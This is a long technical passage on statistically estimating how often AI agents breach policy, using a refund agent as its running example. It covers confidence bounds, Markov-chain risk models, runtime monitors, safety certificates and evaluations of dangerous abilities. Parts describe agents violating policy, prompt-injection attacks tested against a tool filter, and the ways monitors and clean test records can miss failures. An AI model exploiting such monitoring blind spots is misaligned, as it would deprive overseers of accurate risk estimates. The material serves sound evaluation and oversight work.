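A single breach makes a given limit much harder to demonstrate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of agents trained by trial and error, calculates how many episodes are necessary to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. The table compares its figures with those for a stricter limit that the retailer might set:

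| Breaches found | Episodes needed for a 5% limit at 90% confidence | Episodes needed for a 0.5% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 598 |
| 1 | 77 | about 950 |
| 2 | 105 | about 1,260 |

The retailer has to choose its sample size in advance, for a held-out test as well. If it starts with 598 episodes, finds a breach, and extends the sample to 950 and then 1,260, it gives an agent that breaches too often three chances to pass, and the probability of approving such an agent exceeds 5%.

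### Ten episodes from the same customer

The binomial model treats episodes as independent, but a customer who finds a story that persuades the agent to break policy can use it again. Suppose that each customer contributes $m$ episodes and that any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of one customer's number of breaches is

$$m\,r(1-r)+m(m-1)\rho\,r(1-r)=m\,r(1-r)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

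The first term is the variance for independent episodes, and the second adds the effect of each pair. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. With ten episodes per customer and a correlation of 0.1, it equals $1+9\times0.1=1.9$. The 2,000 episodes therefore contain about as much information as $2{,}000/1.9\approx1{,}050$ independent ones, and the interval for 12 breaches widens from 0.31–1.05% to roughly 0.2–1.3%.

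A correlation of 0.1 between a customer's episodes is strong when breaches are rare. If one of the customer's episodes is a breach, the probability that another is too equals $r+\rho(1-r)$, where $r$ is the overall breach rate and $\rho$ is the correlation. When $r$ is 0.6%, the probability is 10.5%, more than seventeen times the overall rate.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the 600 clean episodes came from 60 customers with ten episodes each, they would count as about 316 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.5% to about 0.95%. If all of a customer's episodes always had the same outcome, there would be only 60 independent observations and the bound would be about 5%. The retailer can't estimate the correlation from a sample without breaches, so it has to take the value from an older log that contains breaches or assume a pessimistic one.

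### Failure-free driving

Developers of driverless cars met this problem earlier, with much rarer failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would need

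$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million}$$

miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The relative error of a count $x$ is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so this precision requires $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. The refund agent breaches much more often, but at a rate of 0.6% the retailer would still have to read about 16,000 episodes to find 96 breaches.

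Fleets have since driven such distances. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even its upper end is far below 58. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

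An operator can therefore show that fairly common breaches have a low rate long before it can say much about the rarest ones. To show that the refund agent commits some very costly error in fewer than one episode per million, the retailer would need three million clean episodes, which would take 75 years at its present volume.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An operator may have reasons besides the log to believe that an agent is safe. Bayesian inference combines these reasons with the data. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete prior distribution.

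Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require much less from the assessor, who states only a design goal $g$ for the failure rate and a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets it. Many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate meets the required bound $b$.

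If the test was free of failures, the least favourable prior has just two possible failure rates. It places the probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal, so the system is no better than the assessor claimed. It places the rest just above the bound, where the system is unacceptable but still as likely as possible to pass the test. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence $c$ in the bound satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-g}{1-b}\right)^n.$$

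Zhao and colleagues applied this to the human death rate, with the goal of a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

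For the refund agent, suppose the goal is a breach rate of 0.05% and the required bound is 0.5%. If we start out 90% confident that the agent meets the goal, 166 clean episodes are enough for 95% confidence in the bound. Starting at 50% confidence takes 653 episodes, and starting at 10% takes about 1,140. The number is smaller in the first case mostly because of the prior belief, so that belief needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars this evidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The retailer's equivalent might be payment software that blocks any refund after the fourteenth day, whatever the agent requests.

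Under this method, no amount of failure-free operation can justify a bound stricter than the goal. Once failures occur, the method also requires very large amounts of operation. With 43 deaths, supporting a claim slightly better than the human rate requires 78.9 billion miles under conservative inference, compared with 6.4 billion under a conventional uniform prior. An assessor also cannot reuse the least favourable prior for a different question, because a prior that is pessimistic about a bound may be optimistic about the average failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst case for another question, the probability that software will run without failure in future.

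A longer clean record can even reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who suspects that successive runs may be related. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident beforehand that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants assurance that it fails at most once in 10,000. As clean runs accumulate, confidence in the looser bound rises and then falls. A very long clean record would be surprising even for a system that met its goal, so the assessor gives more weight to other explanations, such as test cases that were too easy or checks that missed failures. The coffee-ordering agent's automatic check, for example, missed every defect in a batch and so recorded no failures.

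The decline does not occur if the assessor believes that the system may have no faults, but confidence then has a ceiling. With 70% prior confidence in a faultless system and a 5% suspicion that runs are positively related, confidence can never exceed about 93%. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the test can detect failures and that one failure does not lead to an endless series. For an agent built on a language model, the belief that it may be faultless would be hard to defend, so an operator should check its detector with planted breaches instead of relying on a longer clean record.

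### Clean tests of a task with several steps

A clean record is harder to interpret when an agent can try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent could set up its own computing infrastructure. In these tests, success is the outcome that evaluators fear. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and let it try several times. If it fails every time, the result is a "clean sheet".

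In their model, the agent must pass $k$ milestones in order and has a budget of $T$ attempts. A checkpoint rule determines how much progress it loses when it fails. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs $k$ successes in a row. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone that it has passed. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability $p$, the probability of finishing is roughly

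$$Tp^k\ \text{ under full reset},\qquad \frac{(Tp)^k}{k!}\ \text{ under full retention}.$$

Other rules lie in between, dividing the milestones into segments and saving progress at the end of each.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out the smallest clean sheet that can show, with error probability $\delta$, that the agent finishes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. When successes are rare, the required number of failed test attempts is approximately

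$$N\approx\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\left(\frac{T^{s}}{s!\,\varepsilon}\right)^{1/K},$$

where $s$ is the number of segments that the agent would rarely complete within its budget and $K$ is the number of milestones in them. The most efficient test divides its attempts equally among these milestones and spends almost none on the rest. With four milestones, the required evidence grows with the fourth root of the budget under full reset, but in direct proportion to it under full retention. For a budget of one million attempts and a limit of one in 10,000, at 97.5% confidence, the two rules require about 1,200 and 16 million failed attempts.

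They also reanalysed published results from 2024 in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The calculation starts like the rule of three. If all milestones have the same success probability $p$, forty failures in a row have probability $(1-p)^{40}$, which falls to 2.5% at $p\approx8.8\%$. Under full reset, four successes in a row could begin at $T-3$ places in a sequence of $T$ attempts, so the probability of finishing is at most $(T-3)p^4$. At $p\approx8.8\%$, this bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact calculation extends the limit to 185. Under full retention, the same forty failures give a limit of only ten attempts.

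These guarantees depend on assumptions that the test does not check. The agent must have no way to skip a milestone or take another route. Its chance of passing a milestone in real use must also be no higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this condition, as would a hidden common cause. Suppose that in one campaign in ten the agent knows a trick that makes every attempt succeed, and otherwise it always fails. Each milestone tested from a fresh start then has a success rate of 10%. If the milestones were independent, the chance of passing two in two attempts would be 1%, but the true chance is 10%. The prepared starting points may also differ from the situations an agent reaches by itself, and earlier research found that milestone tests can underestimate success on the whole task.

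### Extrapolating to rarer events

Counting breaches ignores how close each clean episode came to a breach. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Its basic measure is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one submission of the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

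Small probabilities add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. The greatest danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how extreme they will be by converting each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

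$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share $S$ of queries above a high score falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx v-u\psi.$$

They fit $u$ and $v$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $(\ln n+v)/u$. They convert this score back to a probability.

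To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there are two points instead of ten. One test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent goes from -6 to -4, so it is multiplied by two thirds. Along the straight line, it is multiplied by two thirds again for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

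Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

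Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers repeatedly, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half. Operators of agents would also need repeated sampling. A log contains each request only once, so the retailer would have to replay its riskiest episodes many times in a copy of its systems.

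*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports accurate forecasts from an extreme-value method, using 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst of the remaining 70%. This test is easier because the second group is only about twice as large as the first. The set also consists of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, so a random split probably puts versions of nearly every original in both groups.

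The method can fail badly when the test lacks a kind of query that appears in real use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) say that a forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that will have the highest scores. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. When the dangerous queries differ in kind from the common ones, the scores of the common ones may contain no information about them, and then a better curve will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the models to make their worst scores easier to predict, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

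The rule of three can be used to estimate how common such a missing kind of request could be. If it makes up 0.015% of the retailer's traffic, a log of 20,000 independent episodes has a 5% chance of containing no examples of it, and a million later episodes would contain about 150 examples.

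## How can logs predict the breach rate of a whole task?

If 2 of 252 refund episodes were breaches, the observed breach rate is 0.79%. This count and its interval are enough for a retailer that expects more of the same work. The count is less useful when the work changes, for example when cases take longer, the retailer adds a rule, or customers combine two requests that the log contains only separately. The log then has few or no episodes like the new ones, but it contains many of the steps in them. A model estimates what tends to follow each kind of step and combines those estimates into a breach rate for the whole task.

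### From a log to a Markov chain

The usual model is a Markov chain, which describes an episode as a series of moves between a few states. It assumes that the probability of the next move depends only on the current state.

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent four states. In Safe, nobody is asking for a refund that the policy forbids. In Risky, a customer has asked for one and the agent has not yet settled the matter. Done means that the episode ended properly, and Breach means that the agent paid against policy. The retailer assigns a state to every step in 252 episodes, all of which start in Safe, and counts the moves:

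| From | To Safe | To Risky | To Done | To Breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 900 | 60 | 240 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Risky | 48 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 100 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. From Safe, the agent stays with probability 0.75, moves to Risky with 0.05 and finishes with 0.20. From Risky, it stays with probability 0.40, returns to Safe with 0.48, finishes with 0.10 and breaches with 0.02.

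Let $b_S$ and $b_R$ be the probabilities of ending in Breach when starting from Safe and from Risky. Each equals the average over the possible next moves:

$$b_S = 0.75\,b_S + 0.05\,b_R,\qquad b_R = 0.48\,b_S + 0.40\,b_R + 0.02.$$

The first equation gives $b_S = 0.2\,b_R$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$b_R = \frac{0.02}{0.504}\approx 3.97\%,\qquad b_S\approx 0.79\%.$$

For a chain with many states, a computer does the same calculation with matrices. If $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between the states in which an episode can continue, then $N=(I-Q)^{-1}$ gives the average number of visits to each one. A refund episode spends an average of 4.76 steps in Safe and 0.397 in Risky. Multiplying 0.397 by the 2% chance of a breach at each Risky step again gives 0.79%.

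This result depends heavily on a few rare moves. Relabelling one episode in the log would shift 0.01 of probability from Breach to Done in the Risky row, which would halve the breach rate to 0.40%. Shifting the same 0.01 from "stay" to Done in the Safe row would change the rate only to 0.76%.

The chain's answer equals the observed rate of 2 breaches in 252 episodes. When every episode in the log is complete, a chain fitted by plain counting always reproduces the observed breach rate, whether or not the Markov assumption is true, so this agreement is not evidence for the model. The chain also does not make the rate more certain. The exact 95% interval for 2 breaches in 252 episodes is still 0.1% to 2.8%.

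The chain is useful because changing part of it can predict the breach rate under new conditions. Suppose refund cases become more complicated, so that the agent's probability of finishing from Safe at each step falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and its probability of staying in Safe rises by the same amount. The average episode then lengthens from 5.2 to 9.8 steps, and the predicted breach rate rises to 1.52%. If a new rule instead makes the agent hand over half of the cases that would have entered Risky, the predicted rate falls to 0.36%. Both predictions assume that the rest of the chain stays the same, which may be false. For example, the customers who get past the new rule could be the most persuasive ones.

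### Moves that the log does not contain

None of the 252 episodes went straight from Safe to Breach, so plain counting gives that move a probability of zero, although it may only be rare. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on Markov-chain reliability for agents, handles such gaps with add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every move:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+K},$$

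where $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $c_i$ is the number of all moves from $i$, and $K$ is the number of possible destinations. The refund agent's chance of moving from Risky to Breach becomes 3/104, or 2.9%, and its chance of moving from Safe to Breach becomes 1/1,204. The predicted breach rate almost doubles, from 0.79% to 1.53%.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) adds the imaginary observation only to moves that experts consider possible. If the refund agent cannot make a wrongful payment unless somebody has first asked for one, the move from Safe to Breach stays at zero and the predicted rate is 1.14%. In a small log, the choice of smoothing can affect the predicted rate as much as the breaches themselves do. With a hundred times as many episodes in the same proportions, the choice would hardly matter, since add-one smoothing would raise the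 rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

### Choosing the states

The states determine what the chain can predict. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied how harmless steps can add up to a violation, as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider. They collected 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet across 40 tasks in a simulated office. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules turned these facts into five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated. The recorded data sensitivity and tool power can never fall during a run, so the current level reflects some of what happened earlier.

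*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses an algorithm to define the states by grouping steps with similar features, such as the type of tool or an error code. This takes less work from experts, but the algorithm may not give the steps before a breach a separate state.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, had far more data, though it came from people and conventional software instead of agents. Their log covers 1.6 million events from 251,734 purchases by a multinational company. The chain had 42 states when they defined each state by the current activity alone, and 668 when they added the type of item, the invoice-checking rule, the value, and whether a person or a system acted.

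More detailed states make the Markov assumption more plausible but leave less data for each state. Pal and Bhattacharya counted how often each combination of a state and the action taken in it appeared in the log. With 42 states, 3.2% of the logged decisions belonged to combinations that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. With 668 states, 12.5% did. Counting only states would have missed this shortage, because most states had plenty of data. A retailer should therefore check how often its log contains each move towards a breach, as well as each state.

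A chain with no state for a finished task can greatly overestimate the breach rate. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain has no such state, so a run can end only in Violated, and the predicted chance of an eventual violation is 100% for every run. In fact, 171 of the 357 runs finished without a violation. Deleting Done from the refund chain would likewise raise its breach rate from 0.79% to 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real agents stop when they finish, and they base their predictions on the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps $h$. If $P$ is the full matrix of transition probabilities, this chance is the entry of $P^h$ in the row for the current state and the column for Violated.

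### Does the history matter?

One way to test the Markov assumption is to check whether adding earlier states to the current one improves the prediction of the next. Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level, 81.6% from the last two and 83.6% from the last three. A formal test also rejected the assumption. They kept the simple chain because a version based on the last two levels gave exactly the same results when both were used as warning systems.

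Still, the missing history made the Mild level look riskier than the Critical level. Across all tasks, the chain gave a run at the Mild level a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but a run at the Critical level only 29.5%. Mild steps were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while Critical steps occurred in all types of task. The level therefore partly indicated the type of task. With a separate chain for each type, the chance from Mild was 85% in communication tasks, while the chance from any level was below 5% in system administration and debugging.

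Mixing different kinds of episode causes the largest errors when the operator extrapolates to longer tasks. Suppose one customer in ten tells a story that makes the agent breach at 10% of steps, and the other nine never cause a breach. A log of five-step tasks would show a breach rate of 0.83% per step. A chain that treats all customers alike would correctly give a rate of 4.1% for five-step tasks. For 50-step tasks it would predict 34%, but the true rate would be 9.9%, because nine in ten customers never cause a breach, however long the task.

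*Measuring the Unmeasurable* accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. The first compares it with a chain in which the next state depends on the last two states, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The second uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the predicted and observed numbers of steps in successful runs. On 15 artificial logs in which the next state did depend on the last two, the first check rejected the simpler chain every time, while the second accepted it every time. The second check also leaves out failed runs, so a chain can pass it and still predict breaches wrongly.

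### Results on held-out data

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests its method on seven artificial agents, with 200 runs of each for fitting and 200 held out. The predicted chance of success by any given step was always within 5.3 percentage points of the observed share. A Markov chain generated all of these runs, so the test shows that the method can recover such a chain from noisy records, but not that real agents behave like one. An error of five points would also be far too large for an operator measuring a breach rate below 1%.

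Pal and Bhattacharya's test is closer to practice because they divided real cases by date, using the earliest 80% to build a simple simulated agent and the latest 20% to test it. The agent takes the action that most often followed the current state in the earlier cases. It hands a step to a person if the state has fewer than 50 examples, involves a high value, or leaves the next action too uncertain. An action counts as correct if it matches what the company's staff or software did next, so some actions counted as errors may have been acceptable alternatives.

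At one setting of the uncertainty limit, the model predicted that the agent would choose correctly in 67.5% of the steps it handled itself. The actual figure on the later cases was 63.7%. Across all settings, the predicted and actual figures differed by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 4.0 at most. The prediction for whole cases was much less accurate. Counting steps handed to a person as correct, the model predicted that 40.4% of cases would finish without an error, and 49.6% did.

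The whole-case prediction was too pessimistic, even though the step predictions were too optimistic. Pal and Bhattacharya multiplied the step probabilities as if successes were independent, but correct steps tend to occur in the same routine cases. If an agent gets each of two steps right in 70% of cases, independence implies that 49% of cases are fully correct. If it succeeds at both steps in the same cases, the true figure is 70%. A rate for the whole task therefore needs its own held-out test on whole episodes, even when the single-step predictions have done well on held-out data.

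Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a monitor on 72 held-out runs. It raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a violation is too high. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation (94.7%) and raised false alarms in 4 of the other 34 (11.8%). On average, it gave 3.7 steps of warning before a violation. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the others.

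The monitor knew the type of task, which was a large advantage. In the full set of 357 runs, communication and data-handling tasks account for 180 of the 186 violations and only 20 of the 171 clean runs. A rule that flagged all of these tasks before they began would catch 96.8% of violations and falsely flag 11.7% of clean runs. These figures are nearly identical to the monitor's, so the held-out test gives little evidence that following the run step by step improved detection. Some of the violation labels are also doubtful, because they depended on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote. An agent that removed all confidential details before sending an email could still receive the label Violated.

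### Predicting which runs will fail

A model can also score individual runs by how likely they are to fail. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such a model for twelve public collections of agent runs. Its state is the agent's last recorded activity, such as "search" or "edit", which gives between 7 and 43 states. For each run, they measured how often the agent visited each state, what happened there (such as message lengths and errors), and how surprising its moves were. They then trained a classifier on past outcomes to learn which of these measurements correlate with failure.

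They compared this method with ProbGuard, whose states consist of facts chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the robot moved from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of 16.8%. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls too low.

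The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out runs from five collections, Cho and colleagues' method averaged 0.817, compared with 0.641 for ProbGuard.

This result does not show how ProbGuard performs when used as its designers intended, because no expert facts were available for these collections. Cho and colleagues instead used the last activity as its state, and partly compensated by trying 20 configurations on each collection and reporting the best. Their own method also had information such as error rates, while ProbGuard had only the sequence of activities. The comparison mainly suggests that a chain of activities alone is a weak predictor of failure, and that an operator without expert-defined states should record more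 about each step.

A high AUROC can also come from recognising difficult tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses each task's failure rate as the risk score for all its runs, using no data from the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same risk score. On 80,036 runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks.

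Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested several monitors, including a reconstruction of Cho and colleagues' monitor, on repeated attempts at the same task. Early in a run, the monitors typically scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. In a simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping unpromising runs early became worthwhile only when a monitor's score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Knowing which tasks are difficult helps estimate an overall breach rate, since the rate depends on the mix of tasks. But AUROC cannot validate the estimate because it measures only the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but reduce the predicted breach rate to a tenth of its original value.

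### A ceiling on the breach rate

Some operators need an upper limit on the breach rate more than a best estimate. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that an agent causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. They put a filter between the agent and its tools that permits only certain tool calls in each state. The limit, which they call a certificate, applies to any agent behind the filter, including one that always picks the most dangerous permitted call.

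Each state in the model is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. For each combination of a state and a tool call, the model has a row of probabilities for what may happen next. The calculation has three stages.

**Fixing the sample sizes.** Before looking at the logs, the operator decides how many examples of each row to use, and the calculation takes only the first $n_0$. Choosing $n_0$ after seeing the data would invalidate the simple formula used in the next stage, because an agent's earlier results influence what it does later and so affect how many examples the log contains. If a row has fewer than $n_0$ examples, the calculation allows any probabilities for it, which makes the limit looser but keeps it valid. For logs that somebody has already examined, Baheri and Wei recommend using either a bound that holds at every sample size or a held-out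 part of the log.

**Surrounding each row with a confidence set.** The set contains every row of probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed shares is at most

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $k\ge 2$ is the number of possible results of the call, $R$ is the number of rows, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. Suppose the refund agent has 20 rows, the retailer wants 95% confidence, and one call with three possible results led to a breach in 2% of its first 1,000 uses. Then $\beta$ is about 0.125. Raising one probability means lowering others by the same amount, so at most half of $\beta$ can move to Breach. The highest breach probability in the set is therefore 8.2%. With 100,000 uses it would be 2.6%.

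**Calculating the worst case.** Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the highest possible chance of harm within $k$ steps of state $s$. It equals 1 in every harmful state and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. With no steps left, it is also 0 in every other state that is not harmful. For a state in which the agent can still act,

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a}\ \max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

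where $a$ runs over the permitted calls and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set for that row. At every step, the calculation picks the most dangerous call and the most dangerous probabilities that the logs leave open. If the limit is too high, an algorithm removes permitted calls until it is low enough.

The guarantee assumes that the next state depends only on the current facts and the tool call, that harm is permanent, that the agent can always stop safely by handing control to a person, and that the tools respond in the same way to every agent. The operator must also list every possible result of each call, though not its probability. Only very small departures from the first assumption are tolerable. If earlier events can change the probabilities in a row by a total of $\eta$, the limit over $T$ steps rises by up to $T\eta/2$, which is 8 percentage points for 16 steps and $\eta = 0.01$.

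Baheri and Wei tested the first assumption by checking whether the previous state helped to predict the next one. It did not help in any of the 160 rows they could test in a grid world, or in any of 15 rows in a simulated file system. When they changed the file-system states to omit whether the agent had obtained confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 rows. The test can therefore reveal a missing fact, but passing it does not prove that the states are complete, particularly for rows that appear rarely or never in the log.

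The file system also shows the danger of assuming that moves missing from the logs won't happen. The logs came from a competent agent that never took either of two harmful routes. A conventional model gave those routes a probability of zero and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method treated the unseen calls as completely uncertain and blocked the dangerous ones, which made up 4.2% of all combinations of state and call. With this filter in place, the adversary caused no harm. Baheri and Wei also ran a scripted agent and six configurations of Qwen2.5 language models behind the filter, some of them under attack from instructions hidden in a file. None caused harm in 1,050 episodes in total, although one of the models caused harm in 78.7% of its episodes without the filter.

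In the grid world, Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, so they could check the limit exactly. They generated 100 logs of 12,000 episodes each and built a filter from each log. The true risk was below the certified limit all 100 times. The limit averaged 7.4%, while the true risk from the worst permitted agent averaged 0.8%. In a separate check of one filter, a competent agent caused no harm in 40,000 episodes.

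The gap arises because the method assumes the worst about both the agent and the unknown probabilities. More data reduce only the part of the gap that comes from the unknown probabilities. For one filter, the limit fell from 18.9% with 3,000 episodes to 2.3% with 120,000, compared with a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. An operator can use such a limit to decide whether an agent is safe enough to run, but not to forecast the number of breaches. Over 20,000 episodes, a rate of 7.4% would mean 1,480 breaches, whereas even the worst permitted agent would cause about 160.

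## Why does testing on the calibration data give optimistic results?

The refund chain predicted a breach rate of 0.79%, the same as the rate in the 252 episodes that the retailer had used to build it. A test on those episodes would give the chain a perfect score, although the next 252 might contain no breaches or four. Optimism is the amount by which a test on the calibration data overstates how well an estimate will do on new data. It doesn't mean that the predicted breach rate is too low, because nothing in the chain's construction pushed the 0.79% up or down.

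Overstating a detector's accuracy can make the estimated breach rate too high or too low. If the detector wrongly flags a larger share of clean episodes in new data than it did in the calibration data, the Rogan-Gladen formula subtracts too few false alarms and the estimate is too high. Overstating the sensitivity makes the estimate too low, because the formula then allows for too few missed breaches. The estimate also tends to be too low when choices made using the data favour low rates, for example when the retailer tries several versions of its agent and reports the one with the fewest breaches.

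### Fitted parameters absorb noise

The outcome of an episode depends partly on chance, and a fitted parameter adapts to the chance as well as to any lasting pattern. The statistician Bradley Efron worked out the size of this effect in 1986, in a theory that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) reviews. Let $y_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ was a breach and 0 if it was clean, and let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted probability of a breach. Imagine that the same $n$ episodes happen again with the same probabilities but new outcomes $\tilde y_i$. The expected optimism is the average increase in squared error, which Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write as

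$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\tilde y_i-\hat y_i)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)^2\right]=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

The right-hand side comes from expanding the squares. The terms $y_i^2$ and $\hat y_i^2$ have the same average for old and new outcomes, so only the average of the product $-2y_i\hat y_i$ differs. It differs because an old outcome helped determine the fitted value, whereas a new outcome is independent of it. The covariance measures how strongly the old outcome affected the fitted value.

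For a linear regression with $p$ fitted parameters and outcomes of variance $\sigma^2$, the covariances add up to $p\sigma^2$, so the optimism is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2p}{n}.$$

Suppose the retailer has labelled 2,000 refund episodes, and the true breach rate is 0.6% for every kind of request. If it fits one overall rate, the optimism is a negligible 0.1% of $\sigma^2$. If it fits a separate rate to each of 200 kinds of request, with ten episodes of each, the optimism is 20% of $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then $0.9\sigma^2$ on the calibration data and $1.1\sigma^2$ on new outcomes, while the single rate has an error very close to $\sigma^2$ on both. Testing on the calibration data would therefore favor the separate rates by about 10%, even though their error on new outcomes is about 10% higher.

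The 200 rates still average to the observed overall rate, so the overall rate is not biased. But the retailer will underestimate the breach rate if it acts on the low ones. About 188 of the 200 kinds of request will show no breach in ten episodes by chance. If the retailer stops supervising those kinds because they showed no breaches, their breach rate will still be 0.6%.

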